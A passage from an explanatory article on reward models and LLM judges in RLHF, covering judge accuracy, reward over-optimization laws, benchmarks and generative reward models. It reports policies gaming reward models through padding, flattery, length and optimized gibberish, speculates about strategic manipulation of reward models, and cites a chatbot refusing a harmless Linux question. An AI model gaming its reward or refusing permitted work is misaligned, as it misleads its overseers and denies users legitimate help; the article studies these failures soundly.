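The highest score that Tan and colleagues report, 80.9%, belongs to o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025. Developers have released much stronger ones since, so we can't infer much from it about the best judges of 2026. The differences between subjects are more informative. o3-mini scored about 40 points higher than GPT-4o on code but only 17 points higher on knowledge. A model can work out what a program does by reading it line by line, but it can't deduce a fact about chemistry or law that it never learned.

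Tan and colleagues also built 270 pairs from the answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs to 44.8% on its own, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9% on the same two sets. Claude was therefore particularly inaccurate on questions that it answered inconsistently. The same problem could affect a reward model and a policy built from the same base model, since the two are likely to lack the same facts.

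### Whether judging is easier than answering

Judging an answer is easier than producing one when the judge can check it without already knowing the answer. Finding a mathematical proof may take years, but once someone has written it in a formal language such as Lean, a program can verify every step. Software tests do the same for code, to the extent that they cover what the program should do, but there is no such check for the advice about the chicken.

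In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), West and colleagues questioned whether judging an answer is easier than producing one for generative models. They compared models with people at producing answers, choosing among answers, and answering questions about what the models had produced. The models often matched or beat people at producing answers but did worse than people on the tests of understanding. People who can write an expert answer can usually also recognize one, and West and colleagues argued that this doesn't hold for models. Because they compared models with people, their results don't show that judging is harder than answering for a model. The models they tested were also of the GPT-4 generation.

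Tan and colleagues made the comparison within each model, by having four of their judges solve the problems behind the pairs.

| Model | Mathematics: solved / judged | Code: solved / judged | Overall: solved / judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9 / 75.0 | 73.8 / 59.5 | 54.6 / 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.7 / 66.1 | 88.1 / 64.3 | 64.6 / 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63.3 / 69.6 | 66.7 / 50.0 | 57.7 / 56.9 |
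| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.5 / 64.3 | 64.3 / 26.2 | 40.3 / 47.1 |

Judging was easier than solving in mathematics and harder in code, where the judges had to read the programs without running them. Overall, judging and solving were about equally hard, which is a poor result because the judges only had to choose between two answers. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the problems. If it had solved each problem first, picked the answer that matched its own, and made one random choice whenever its solution was wrong, it would have judged about 77% of the pairs correctly. It judged only 56.6% correctly, although the instructions told it to write its own answer first. That is close to the 54.6% it would have scored by picking the wrong answer every time it couldn't solve the problem. Contradictory verdicts explain some of the shortfall, but a judge also tends to prefer a wrong answer when it makes the same mistake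 itself.

In Olympiad mathematics, by contrast, LLM judges have often assessed solutions correctly even though leading models failed to solve most of the problems soundly. In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models*, Sheng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) gave 29 models 200 new problems about inequalities. Each problem has a short final answer, but a solution passed only if four specialized LLM judges also found no flaw in the reasoning. One judge looked for arguments that generalize from a few examples, and the others looked for logical gaps, unjustified approximations and calculation errors. OpenAI's o1 passed on only 8% of the problems, and its later o3 leveled off at about 31%. The first three judges agreed with human labels 91% to 96% of the time, and the calculation judge did so 71% of the time.

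These judges could detect flaws that the strongest models of the time couldn't avoid, probably because each judge looked for only one kind of mistake. They may have been less accurate on the test itself, because Sheng and colleagues checked them on solutions to a separate set of problems, including some that experts had considered too easy for the test. Many solutions with the right final answer also contained unsound steps, and an automatic check of the final answer alone would have rewarded them.

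### How many human labels a judge can save

A judge with gaps in its knowledge can still be useful if people check some of its verdicts. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) calculates how much human work such a judge can save in measuring what share of a new model's answers are right.

People mark $n$ answers, chosen at random. The judge marks the same answers and a much larger number, $N$, of others. Write $s$ for a person's mark and $\tilde s$ for the judge's, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The estimate is

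$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\tilde s_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\big(s_j-\tilde s_j\big)$$

where the first sum covers the answers that only the judge marked and the second covers those that people marked too. Suppose the judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. On 500 others, it passes 82% and people pass 75%. The judge is too generous by 7 points, so the corrected estimate is 73%.

Mixing this estimate with the plain average of the human marks, in the best proportions, makes it more precise. The result is as precise as one from $\tau n$ human marks alone, where

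$$\tau \le \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

and $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's marks and people's. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method does better in this setting. Their main theorem covers a judge that agrees with people on at least half of the answers, but on no larger a share than the model gets right. In that case $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so $\tau$ is at most 2. However many verdicts the judge gives, it can at most halve the number of human marks needed.

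Suppose a new model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge agrees with people on 90 of the 100. In the best case, the judge flags all ten wrong answers and ten right ones. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.44 and $\tau$ is 1.8, so 556 human marks combined with the judge's give as precise an estimate as 1,000 human marks alone. The gain is limited because the judge makes as many mistakes as the model, and its false alarms make the model's errors harder to count. If the judge's ten mistakes are instead five false alarms and five missed errors, $\tau$ falls to 1.25.

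The limit holds only if people mark a random sample of the answers and assume nothing in advance about how biased the judge is toward a particular model. Comparing the judge's agreement with the model's accuracy makes sense only if judging is about as hard as answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 4. In tests on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the saving stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of yes or no helped slightly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and lets them vary between groups of answers, which matters when a judge does well on some questions and guesses on others.

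The same paper by Dorner and colleagues shows how a judge's uncorrected verdicts can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and marks other models by whether they agree with it. Model A gets every question right that the judge does, and 80% overall. Model B gets every question right that A does, and 90% overall. A differs from the judge on 10% of the questions and B on 20%, so A scores 90% and B scores 80%, and any further improvement would lower either model's score.

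The limit of two concerns the number of human marks needed to estimate an average. It doesn't carry over to training, which uses the score of each individual answer. A judge that overscores every answer by the same amount gives a wrong average but does no harm in training. Subtracting 7 points corrects the average but doesn't identify the wrong answers the judge passed, which training would reinforce. A judge that saves few human marks could still train a policy well if it is right more often than wrong about which answer is better and its errors have no pattern that the policy can learn.

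### When the reward model is weaker than its policy

A strong model might learn more from a weak judge than the judge itself can do. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on known answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured success as the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

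$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{strong model on weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model on true labels} - \text{weak model}}$$

If the weak model scores 65%, and the strong model scores 75% when trained on true labels and 66% when trained on the weak model's labels, the strong model has recovered 10% of the gap.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. In reward modeling, where the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, the larger model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%. First training it to write the answers in the comparison data, without preference labels, raised the share recovered by another 10 to 20 percentage points.

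That experiment is only indirect evidence about RLHF, because its strong model was being trained as a reward model. In RLHF the strong model is the policy, which never sees the labels and learns only from scores. Still, the result suggests that developers shouldn't count on a strong model to ignore a weak judge's mistakes about what people prefer. A policy that recognizes those mistakes might still learn to give the answers the judge wrongly prefers, since training favors whichever answer scores higher.

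A weak reward model can still be useful, as InstructGPT showed with one much smaller than its policy. Tan and colleagues conclude that a specialized scorer built from a weak model can judge a stronger one, and their 8-billion-parameter Skywork model picked the right one of two GPT-4o answers 62.3% of the time. Using it to choose between the two would raise the share of right answers from 50% to 62%, but it would still reward the wrong answer in 38% of pairs. A larger reward model might not help much, since the 27-billion-parameter model scored only two points higher, a difference that could easily be chance with 350 pairs.

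Supplying the answer helped much more in the finance experiment. On the questions that each judge had got wrong, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a kappa of 0.63 when given the expert's answer, compared with 0.30 for GPT-4o without it. The drawback is the time required, since the professionals needed about an hour to write and check each question and its answer. At that rate, one person would need about 15 years of full-time work to write references for the roughly 31,000 prompts in the last stage of InstructGPT's training. But the same reference can be used to judge every answer that the policy writes to a prompt, and Krumdick and colleagues found that people can verify a model's answer instead of writing their own. Requests for a poem or a letter, however, have no single right answer to use as a reference.

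## What happens to a model trained on flawed scores

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, whether they score highly because they are good or because the reward model misreads them. Once the policy has made the improvements that the reward model scores correctly, most of the remaining ways to raise the score rely on misreadings. An error that affects one answer in a hundred at the start of training can therefore affect nearly every answer by the end.

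Suppose a reward model correctly prefers "throw it out" to "reheat it" as advice about unsafe chicken, but also gives extra points for reassurance. The policy first learns to tell users to throw the chicken out. It can then raise its score further by adding that a small taste would probably do no harm.

### Random errors and systematic errors

The effect of flawed scores is easiest to calculate for best-of-n sampling, in which the policy stays fixed and the reward model picks the highest-scoring of n answers. Suppose the quality of the answers follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, and each score is the quality plus an independent error that follows a bell curve with the same variance. The scores then have a variance of 2. The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is on average 1.77 × √2 = 2.50 above the mean.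 Quality and error contribute equally to the variance of the scores, so each accounts on average for half of that 2.50. The chosen answer's quality is therefore on average 1.25 above the mean, compared with 1.77 if the scores had no error.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule. With quality $q$, error $e$ and score $s$ all measured from their averages,

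$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

The fraction is always positive, so a higher score still means higher quality on average. With 1,000 draws instead of 16, the winning score in the example rises to 4.58 and the quality to 2.29. Random error makes up half of that score, but error of this kind never turns the gain in quality into a loss. The rule requires light-tailed errors, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare.

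Even a few large scoring errors can make the chosen answer worse as more answers are drawn. Suppose a scorer is perfect except that it gives 20 extra points to one answer in 1,000, regardless of quality. Among 16 draws, the chance of getting such an answer is 1.6%, and the highest-scoring answer has an average quality of 1.74. Among 1,000 draws, the chance rises to 63%, and the average quality drops to about 1.4.

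A systematic error depends on some feature of the answer, so the policy can learn to produce that feature. Suppose longer answers are better, but only up to a point. An answer whose length is $L$ standard deviations above the policy's starting average has a quality of $L - L^2/4$, but the reward model has learned only that longer is better and scores it $L$. For small changes in length, the score tracks quality well. Quality peaks at $L = 2$, returns to its starting value at $L = 4$, and is 3 points below it at $L = 6$, while the score keeps rising and reaches 6. Best-of-n would rarely select answers that long, since only about one answer in 32,000 starts out at $L = 4$ or beyond. Reinforcement learning can reach those lengths because it shifts the policy's usual length, and the next round of training starts from the longer answers.

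In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately tested an extreme case. They trained Qwen3 8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words, regardless of whether the answer was right. During training, the reward rose from about −0.5 to +1.7, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0%, no better than guessing, to 7.2%.

Missing answers account for the fall. The instructions asked for the "yes" or "no" at the end, and the policy could write at most 256 tokens. As its texts grew to fill that limit, they were often cut off before the answer, and the share with a usable answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Only about 35 texts still had one, too few to show whether the policy's legal reasoning had changed. A KL penalty with a $\beta$ of 0.02, the same value as InstructGPT's, didn't prevent the collapse.

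This collapse shows how quickly a policy can learn a feature that the reward overvalues. Its size is weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, because a learned reward model responds to much more than word count, and a longer limit might have left room for the answers.

### How true reward rises and then falls

To find out when training starts to do harm, researchers need to measure the true quality of a policy's answers at many points, and paying people for that many judgments is expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels, as ordinary reward models are trained on people's choices.

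The researchers optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each of the smaller models, both by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and used the gold model to track the true reward. It rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's own score kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these two formulas fit the true reward well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

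Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient, which uses the same symbol. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method, the reward model's size and the amount of data.

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. The example in the table uses this formula with made-up values, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$.

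| Answers drawn (n) | Distance (d) | True reward gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

The true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 1.67$, or about best-of-43. Most of the gain comes from the first few draws, and the reward falls slowly after the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 draws, then tested it on up to 60,000, where it still predicted the true reward well.

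With the same two values, the formula for reinforcement learning peaks much later, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1} = 10.3$. The real values differ between the methods, so this isn't a fair comparison, but Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further for the same improvement. Some of that movement is unrelated to the reward. When they compared the methods at equal reward-model scores instead of equal distances, the two looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. The safe distance therefore differs between the methods.

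Larger reward models had a lower $\beta$. In the example, halving $\beta$ to 0.15 would double the peak gain to 1.67 and move the peak from best-of-43 to about best-of-180,000. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could keep $\alpha$ the same for every size of reward model and vary only $\beta$. They suggest that $\beta$ mainly reflects how the reward model handles answers unlike those it learned from, so a lower $\beta$ means that it handles them better.

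More data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the result substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference.

Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, trained against the same reward model, reached their highest true reward at almost the same distance from their starting points, so the larger policy did not over-optimize more. It gained less from training because it started with better answers. This is mildly reassuring about pairing a strong policy with a weak reward model, although the comparison covers only two policy sizes.

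Larger models of the same family generally have a better grasp of language, so the effect of reward-model size is some of the best evidence that a better grasp delays the harm. But the gold model was only a stand-in for people. If it scored long answers too highly, the experiment would not have counted the same bias in a smaller reward model as an error. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their setup leaves out any gap between the gold model's scores and what people want.

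### Later tests of the laws

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested whether over-optimization also happens without a separate reward model, in DPO and related methods. With no reward-model score to compare with a gold score, it used GPT-4 to judge how often the policy's answers beat human-written ones. The formula for reinforcement learning fit these win rates too, with about half the error of a simple quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the tradeoff between distance and win rate. It did not stop over-optimization and may have made it worse, so removing one shortcut may leave others available.

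The most recent retest concerns data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much true reward a given number of comparisons can support. They prove, in a simplified model, that the gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward across answers, and $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a prompt. If $K$ is small, the policy can't move far enough to use the information in the comparisons. If $M$ is small, moving further doesn't help and risks over-optimization. With $p = 1$, the gain is at most 3.9 standard deviations with a thousand comparisons and 5.4 with a million, so a thousand times as much data raises the limit by only 38%.

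In one experiment, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labeled up to 300,000 pairs of answers. Reward models with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters learned from those labels and then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on the square root of $\ln M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak true reward, compared with 57.1% for a straight line. A curve based on $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the exact shape of the curve. The pattern held when noise changed a third of the labels.

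Aouad and colleagues used no human labels and did not train a policy by reinforcement learning. Their proof assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent, so you can't learn anything about a third answer by comparing two others. But a reward model with a grasp of language generalizes from one answer to another, and the reward models in the experiment had to do so because the test prompts were new. The theory therefore can't fully explain why the curve fit the data, and it doesn't rule out that a reward model with a better grasp of language would learn more from the same comparisons.

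### Why test accuracy doesn't settle a reward model's worth

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on pairs it hasn't seen. Gao and colleagues found weak support for using a similar measure, loss on unseen pairs. In their experiments, reward models with the same loss seemed to hold up about equally well under optimization, whatever their size. But those models came from one family and were trained on one gold model's labels for answers from the policy they would later score. Under less uniform conditions, accuracy has been a much poorer guide to how well a reward model holds up.

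Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call the problem objective mismatch. The reward model learns to predict people's choices, the policy learns to raise the reward model's score, and developers then judge the policy by benchmarks or users' opinions. Success in one doesn't guarantee success in the next, although developers commonly assume that a rising reward means an improving model. The paper cites Meta's Llama 2 chatbot, which refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, which just means stopping a program. A reward model that overvalues refusals could cause this and still be highly accurate on ordinary pairs of responses.

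Lambert and Calandra ran no experiments of their own, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) soon reported an example of the problem they described. It found that, among the top reward models, policies trained on those with higher RewardBench scores tended to perform worse.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) designed a harder benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, and checked it against practical use. Most of its 1,865 prompts have one right answer among four, so guessing gets 25%. They used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on seven standard tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and other skills. The correlation between benchmark score and average test result was 0.87, so the benchmark is a good guide to how well a reward model chooses among finished answers.

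A reward model's benchmark score was a much weaker guide to its usefulness in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy from the open Tülu 3 family. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The worst reward models led to worse results, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar averages, close to the 60.3 of a Tülu 3 model trained with DPO. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did not improve the policy at all on many tests. These had been built from a different starting model than the policy or trained on different prompts.

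The researchers reported only the checkpoint that scored best on the tests from each set of training runs, so their results leave out any later decline. The similar results therefore show that many reward models can bring a policy to about the same peak, but not that a developer could safely keep training on any of them.

One reason for the gap between accuracy and usefulness is that accuracy counts only which answer scores higher and ignores by how much. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of answers that score above the policy's average, in proportion to the difference. If "throw it out" scores 1.01 and "reheat it" scores 1.00, the ranking is right but the policy hardly changes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures this by reward variance, the variance of the scores across answers that the policy is likely to write. The paper proves that the time needed for a given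 gain in reward grows at least in proportion to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold. The result holds even for a reward model that ranks every pair correctly. (Multiplying all scores by ten would raise the variance without adding information, so the researchers put all the reward models on the same scale before comparing them.)

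In the experiments, the researchers again treated the scores from a high-quality reward model as the truth. They trained other reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public dataset. They also made an artificial reward model by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
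|---|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned only from the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed scores led to much slower improvement than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, one of the learned reward models improved the true reward faster than the true scores did. After longer training, the true reward under the learned models leveled off sooner and could fall. High variance speeds up training but doesn't ensure that the true reward keeps rising. In another experiment, with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward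 did not rise to match.

After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers. The negative correlation is partly due to the artificial reward model, which had perfect accuracy but the lowest variance, and the experiment included only a few reward models. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

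The accuracy columns may also help explain the problem with mismatched reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiments. The third reward model in the table would rank highest among the learned ones on a benchmark built from other models' answers, but it was the least accurate of them on the answers it would actually score.

Benchmarks also can't cover answers that appear only when an optimizer searches for high scores. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that the reward model ranked first on RewardBench 2 scored optimized gibberish above GPT-5's answers in 97.6% to 100% of cases. Random tokens averaged −3.42, against +17.48 for GPT-5's answers, so a developer who tested the reward model on random tokens would have concluded that it could recognize gibberish.

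### Why RLHF worked with weak reward models

The success of RLHF models such as InstructGPT is an obvious objection to the claim that a reward model's weak grasp of language does great harm. According to Lambert and Calandra, the reward models of RLHF's first years typically reached only 60% to 75% accuracy on unseen pairs, yet people strongly preferred the policies trained on them.

A policy can improve despite flawed scores partly because it already has its own language ability. Choosing one of 16 answers takes at most four bits of information, equivalent to four yes-or-no decisions, and the policy supplies the grammar, facts and structure of the chosen answer. The scores therefore need to favor good answers only slightly, as long as the policy already writes some. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a reward model with 12 million parameters improved the true reward of a policy 100 times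 its size before over-optimization set in. Shen and colleagues' reward models scored near chance on Contrast Instructions, yet the policy trained on one nearly always stayed on topic.

The KL penalty also keeps the policy close to sensible text. If the trained policy always wrote the same string of 100 nonsense tokens, and the frozen copy of the starting policy gave each token a probability of one in 1,000, the penalty at InstructGPT's setting would be 0.02 × 100 × ln 1,000 = 13.8. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a difference of 13.8 corresponds to a preference of a million to one, so the policy would gain from writing the nonsense only if the reward model overscored it by a huge margin. Stopping training early has much the same effect as the penalty. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, though they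 caution that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

Finally, crude scores can be enough for modest changes. In the best-of-16 example with equal variances, the scorer ranks 75% of pairs correctly, the top of Lambert and Calandra's range, and still achieves a gain of 1.25 out of a possible 1.77. A similar scorer with 60% accuracy would gain about 0.55. Much of the behavior that early RLHF needed to instill was also easy to recognize, such as answering a question instead of continuing it, following an explicit instruction, or refusing a dangerous request. This explanation fits Malik and colleagues' finding that reward models of very different accuracy produced similar results.

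### When these protections run out

The KL penalty is weakest against errors in fluent text. In Liu and colleagues' example about Schrödinger's cat, an empty remark raised the score of a wrong answer by 0.19. Suppose the frozen copy adds such a remark to one answer in ten. If the policy adds it every time, the penalty is 0.02 × ln 10 = 0.05, about a quarter of the increase in score. The penalty strongly deters nonsense, but it has little effect on padding, flattery or confident falsehoods that the frozen copy already writes occasionally.

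Crude scores are no longer enough once the policy has made the easy improvements and the reward model has to judge whether a fact is right or a program works. On code, Wang and colleagues' standard reward model performed close to chance. Training on such scores barely moves the policy toward correct code, but the scores may consistently favor a certain style, which the policy will then adopt.

A reward model that suited the starting policy can also become a poor match for the improved one. Its training pairs may contrast helpful answers with useless ones, which the policy seldom writes after some training. If the reward model gives the remaining answers nearly the same score, the reward variance is low and progress slows. If it gives them different scores, those scores are likely to be wrong more often, because the answers are unlike those it learned from. Developers who want to keep training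 therefore usually collect fresh comparisons on the policy's new answers.

The policy's own ability protects it only when the right answer is already among those it is likely to give. If none of its 16 answers about the chicken mentions the toxins, choosing among them can't add that fact. Greater ability could also become a danger if it lets a policy manipulate the reward model strategically. Gao and colleagues considered their policies too weak to do this, and warned that their scaling laws may break down for systems that can.

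## Reward models that reason in words before they score

A policy learns to exploit whatever its reward model misreads, so a reward model that understands language better should leave less to exploit. Some developers have kept the scalar reward model and trained it on many more comparisons. Others have the reward model reason through an answer in a written assessment before scoring it.

### More comparisons, better checked

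Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, kept the single score and the Bradley–Terry loss and focused on the data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. They then trained eight reward models, with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters, on the 26 million pairs that passed their checks.

People labeled a small set of pairs under strict rules. They had to use a search engine for factual questions and have a language model run the program for code. The researchers then tested a reward model on these pairs. For each pair it ranked wrongly, they took up to eight similar pairs from the pool, and language models labeled those, with human-labeled examples in the prompt. The researchers also took a few similar pairs when the model ranked a pair correctly but with some doubt. They took four if it gave the right answer a probability of 0.6, and one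 if the probability was 0.9. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. For the remaining tens of millions, reward models from the first stage helped decide which existing labels to trust, without human involvement.

The table compares one of the new models with its 2024 predecessor on RM-Bench, the test that varies content and style separately. Both models have 8 billion parameters and are built on Llama 3.1. The newer model's figures are leaderboard results that Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) reproduce in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*.

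| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B (2025) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The newer model rarely scores an elaborate wrong answer above a plain right one. On the same rough bell-curve estimate as before, the average gap in favor of the right answer rose from 0.67 to 1.64 standard deviations, while the bonus for elaborate style fell only from 0.75 to 0.54. Most of the improvement therefore came from better separating right answers from wrong ones.

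A stronger base model helped too. Within the Qwen3 family, overall accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 74.4% with 0.6 billion parameters to 82.6% with 8 billion. Even the smallest model beat the 67.6% scored by Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model from 2024. The smallest model scored 67.6% on JudgeBench, many of whose pairs test college-level knowledge. A model that small is unlikely to have stored many of those facts, so it has probably learned signs that tend to go with wrong answers. Some of the public training pairs may also resemble those in the benchmarks.

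### How a generative reward model reaches a score

A scalar reward model computes its number in one pass and has no chance to work through a difficult answer. A generative reward model writes its assessment out, and each word it writes becomes part of the text that it uses to produce the next one. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of R1, and Tsinghua University built a model of this kind called DeepSeek-GRM, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. On the chicken question, it would go through these steps:

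1. It reads the question and all the candidate answers in one prompt.
2. It writes principles for judging this particular question. They might put safe advice first and a clear explanation second.
3. It writes a critique that compares the answers with those principles. The critique might point out that "reheat it" ignores toxins that survive heating.
4. It gives each answer a whole number from 1 to 10, which a program then extracts from the text.

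Good principles help, but models don't reliably write them. On a set of hard chat questions, GPT-4o's accuracy was 76.1% without principles and 75.9% with principles it wrote itself. It rose to 77.8% when the researchers supplied only principles that had already led to correct scores. For Gemma 2 27B, the three figures were 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0%. Selecting principles this way requires knowing the correct verdicts, so it can't be done in practice.

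DeepSeek-GRM therefore learns to write principles and critiques together, in two stages. In the first, a model writes several assessments of answers whose correct ranking is known. The researchers discard the assessments that reach the wrong ranking, along with questions on which every attempt succeeded, and fine-tune the model on the rest. They also tried putting the correct verdict in the prompt for some assessments, but the model then sometimes skipped the reasoning in its critiques. The second stage is reinforcement learning. An assessment receives a reward of +1 if it gives the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise, regardless of the quality of its principles and critique.

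Because the model can write a different assessment each time, developers can sample several and add up the scores. If three assessments score "throw it out" 8, 7 and 9, and "reheat it" 8, 5 and 3, the first is a tie, but the totals are 24 and 16. A scalar model gives the same answer the same score every time, so running it again adds nothing. Liu and colleagues also trained a second model, itself a scalar reward model, to predict which assessments were correct, and counted only the half it rated highest.

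### Whether writing improves the scores

The DeepSeek team built all the models in this table on Gemma 2 27B and used compatible data for the ones it trained. PPE Preference uses people's choices between chatbots, PPE Correctness uses right and wrong answers to exam-style questions, and RMB is a benchmark that includes best-of-n selection. The last column is the average.

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Overall |
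|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Prompted LLM judge | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one assessment | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, best half of 32 votes | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

With one assessment, the generative model beat the scalar model by 1.3 points overall. It did much better on two benchmarks and worse on the other two. Its largest deficit was on PPE Correctness, where it was still 3.5 points behind even with 32 filtered votes. A critique is least useful when the judge model can't identify the right answer, because it can write a fluent argument for the wrong one.

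Voting also requires the model to pick its words with some randomness, since otherwise every vote would be the same. That randomness lowers the accuracy of a single assessment from 69.9% to 67.9%, so about two of the 3.1 points that 32 votes add only make up for this loss. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. On a sample of 300 RewardBench questions, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 did worse than a 236-billion-parameter model that had been through only the first training stage.

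The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Qwen3 later scored 93.7% on RewardBench and 81.2% on RMB, well above DeepSeek-GRM's best results, without reasoning in words first. But it learned from about 100 times as many pairs. Generative models can do well with far less data when they start from a strong base model. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists a 32-billion-parameter generative model called J1 that was trained on 22,000 pairs and scored 93.6% on RewardBench and 90.3% on RM-Bench. An 8-billion-parameter J1 built on Llama and trained on the same number of pairs scored only 73.4% on RM-Bench and 42.0% on JudgeBench.

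Writing also takes much more computing power than producing one number, especially if the judge compares answers two at a time. Sixteen answers to one prompt make 120 pairs, or 240 if the judge reads each pair in both orders. Song and colleagues trained a generative model to score each answer separately, which needs only 16 assessments, and they did it with ordinary preference pairs. For each pair, the model writes $G$ assessments of the preferred answer, with scores $s^c_i$, and $G$ of the rejected one, with scores $s^r_j$. The Bradley–Terry probability becomes an average over all combinations:

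$$\hat p = \frac{1}{G^2}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\sigma\big(s^c_i-s^r_j\big)$$

Each assessment's reward is its share of this average. Suppose the preferred answer scores 7 and 8 in two assessments, and the rejected answer scores 6 and 8. For the preferred answer, the assessment with a score of 8 earns 0.69 and the one with a score of 7 earns 0.50, so training reinforces the higher score for the better answer. The resulting models beat earlier generative models that score answers one at a time by an average of 2.8% on three benchmarks.

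### Right verdicts from the wrong differences

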